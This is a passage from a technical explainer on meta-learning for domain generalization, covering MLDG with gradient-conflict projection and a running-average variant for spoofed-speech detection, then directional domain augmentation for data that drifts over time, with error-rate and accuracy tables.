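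Their solution is to put several domains on each side of every split, so that at least some differ. They use two sets of domains. The smaller has 12 domains, made up of the six attacks of ASVspoof 2019, each with and without added noise, as in the October 2026 method with a perturbed virtual step. The larger has 22 attack types from three collections. Two domains drawn at random from the 22 come from the same collection 31% of the time. With three domains on each side, all six come from the same collection in fewer than one in a thousand draws.

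Larger groups can make the two sides very similar, however. If each side contains 11 of the 22 domains, both will nearly always include attacks from all three collections. Holding out a whole collection would simulate the change more directly, but would leave only three possible splits.

### Removing conflicting gradients

Splits with a large shift create another difficulty. In more than 43% of training steps, the gradients from the training part and the held-out part had a negative inner product, so reducing one loss tended to raise the other. Let $F$ be the gradient of the training part and $G$ that of the held-out part. When $F\cdot G<0$, the method replaces $G$ with

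$$G'=G-\frac{G\cdot F}{\|F\|^2}\,F,$$

which is at right angles to $F$. In the earlier two-parameter example, $F=(-1,-1)$ and $G=(-1,3)$, so $G'=(-2,2)$. The model then follows $F+\beta G'$, and a small enough step always lowers the loss on the training part.

This correction can undo what MLDG adds to pooled training. In the one-parameter example, the two gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between the two minima, so the projection removes $G$ entirely. Each update then follows only the gradient of the domain in the training part. If the domains swap roles at random, the parameter settles around 0.5, where pooled training also ends. With many parameters, the projection can leave most of $G$ in place.

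Because each batch is small, $F$ changes direction sharply from step to step. The newer version therefore uses a running average of $F$ to detect and remove conflicts:

$$\bar F\leftarrow0.99\,\bar F+0.01\,F.$$

If the noise is independent between steps, the average has about 1/199 of the variance of a single gradient. The update still uses the current $F$. With random splits, every domain appears in the training part equally often, so $\bar F$ approximates the gradient of pooled training. The method therefore removes the part of the held-out gradient that opposes pooled training. Another version checks for conflicts separately in each of the network's roughly 570 parameter blocks.

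### Error rates on unseen speech

The table gives equal error rates (lower is better) for models trained on the 12 domains and tested on two unseen collections, In-the-Wild and Fake-or-Real.

| Training | Conformer, In-the-Wild | Conformer, Fake-or-Real | AASIST, In-the-Wild | AASIST, Fake-or-Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, without noisy copies | 7.8% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| Pooled, same 12 domains | 7.3% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
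| MLDG | 6.5% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| MLDG with projection | 6.0% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| With the running average | 5.7% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 2.9% |

MLDG beat pooled training on the same data in only one of the four tests. The version with the running average beat pooled training in all four and cut the mean error rate from 6.2% to 4.6%. The paper's headline improvement of 45.2% comes from a different test set, which Qin and colleagues classify as close to the training data.

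Some of these differences may be due to chance, and the paper calls for more random seeds. Changing the decay rate of the running average from 0.88 to 0.90 raised the Conformer's error on Fake-or-Real from 4.3% to 5.4%. Such a small change should hardly matter, so a half-point difference on this test is weak evidence. The gains with AASIST, about 2 points on each collection, are more convincing.

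With 22 domains and a third network, the average error on six test sets, including In-the-Wild and Fake-or-Real, was 14.3% for pooled training, 13.9% for MLDG and 12.9% with the running average. The relative reduction ranged from 31% on In-the-Wild to 2% on the unseen part of CFAD, one of the three training collections. That part contains new attacks and new sources of real speech, and pooled training had its highest error there, 24.3%, so a large shift can occur within a collection as well as between collections. On the ASVspoof 5 test set, every nested version did worse than pooled training.

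The scores for MLDG and plain projection in this test are identical to those in an earlier paper, *DGS-MLDG* (Qin, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The virtual step size is 0.01 in that paper and 0.001 by default in the newer one. If the version with the running average used the smaller step, part of its advantage could come from the step size. The earlier paper does support projecting $G$ rather than $F$. Projecting $F$ raised the error on one Chinese test set, ADD 2023 R1, from 17.8% to 20.4%, above the 19.2% of pooled training.

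### Predicting the next domain

When domains follow one another in time, a model can learn the direction of the change. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Foresee What You Will Learn*, proposed directional domain augmentation (DDA), which learns to transform data from one domain to resemble data from the next. They assume that the same transformation applies at every step.

In the linear version, $X_t$ and $Y_t$ are the inputs and labels of domain $t$, $h_t$ is its best linear classifier, and the matrix $\psi$ is the transformation. The nested problem is

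$$\min_\psi\sum_t\|Y_t-X_t\psi\,h_{t+1}\|^2,\qquad h_{t+1}=\arg\min_h\|Y_{t+1}-X_{t+1}h\|^2 .$$

For each pair of domains, the outer loss is lowest when $\psi h_{t+1}=h_t$, so the transformation has to make the next domain's classifier work on the current domain's data. With $d$ input features, each pair gives $d$ equations for the $d^2$ entries of $\psi$, so the method needs at least $d+1$ source domains. In a two-dimensional example where the class boundary turns by 12 degrees at each step, every entry of the learned matrix was within 0.01 of the true rotation. Accuracy on the next domain was 94.6%, compared with 59.2% for pooled training.

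The version for deep networks would need hundreds of domains to determine a linear map of its features this way, so it learns a neural network instead. It also reverses the two levels. The inner problem fits a classifier to generated features, and the outer problem tests that classifier on the real next domain. Before deployment, DDA generates features for the coming domain and fits the final classifier to them. Unlike MLDG, it uses an inner step to produce the final model, but it still needs no target data.

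| Data | Pooled training | MLDG | Best earlier method | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, rotating boundary | 59.2% | 53.6% | 88.4% | 99.6% |
| Artificial, sine-shaped boundary | 56.3% | 54.7% | 66.8% | 98.4% |
| Yearbook portraits | 90.3% | 91.5% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| Rotated digits | 78.2% | 82.8% | 84.7% | 86.2% |
| Forest types | 59.8% | 60.9% | 63.6% | 65.3% |
| Eye disease, ordered by patient age | 71.2% | 72.3% | 73.1% | 74.1% |
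| Traffic cameras | 96.6% | 97.3% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

DDA's largest gains were on the two artificial datasets, where the drift follows a simple rule. On the other five, it beat the best earlier method by 0.1 to 1.7 points and beat MLDG by 1.0 to 4.4 points.

Predictions further ahead are much less accurate, even when the drift is perfectly regular. After training on digits rotated by 0 to 75 degrees in steps of 15, DDA reached 92.3% accuracy at 90 degrees, 77.0% at 105 and 55.8% at 120. The accuracy of pooled training fell from 81.0% to 39.9% over the same range. Users can check for steady drift before deployment by predicting the latest source domain from the earlier ones. This check is not possible for hospitals or attack types, which have no natural order.
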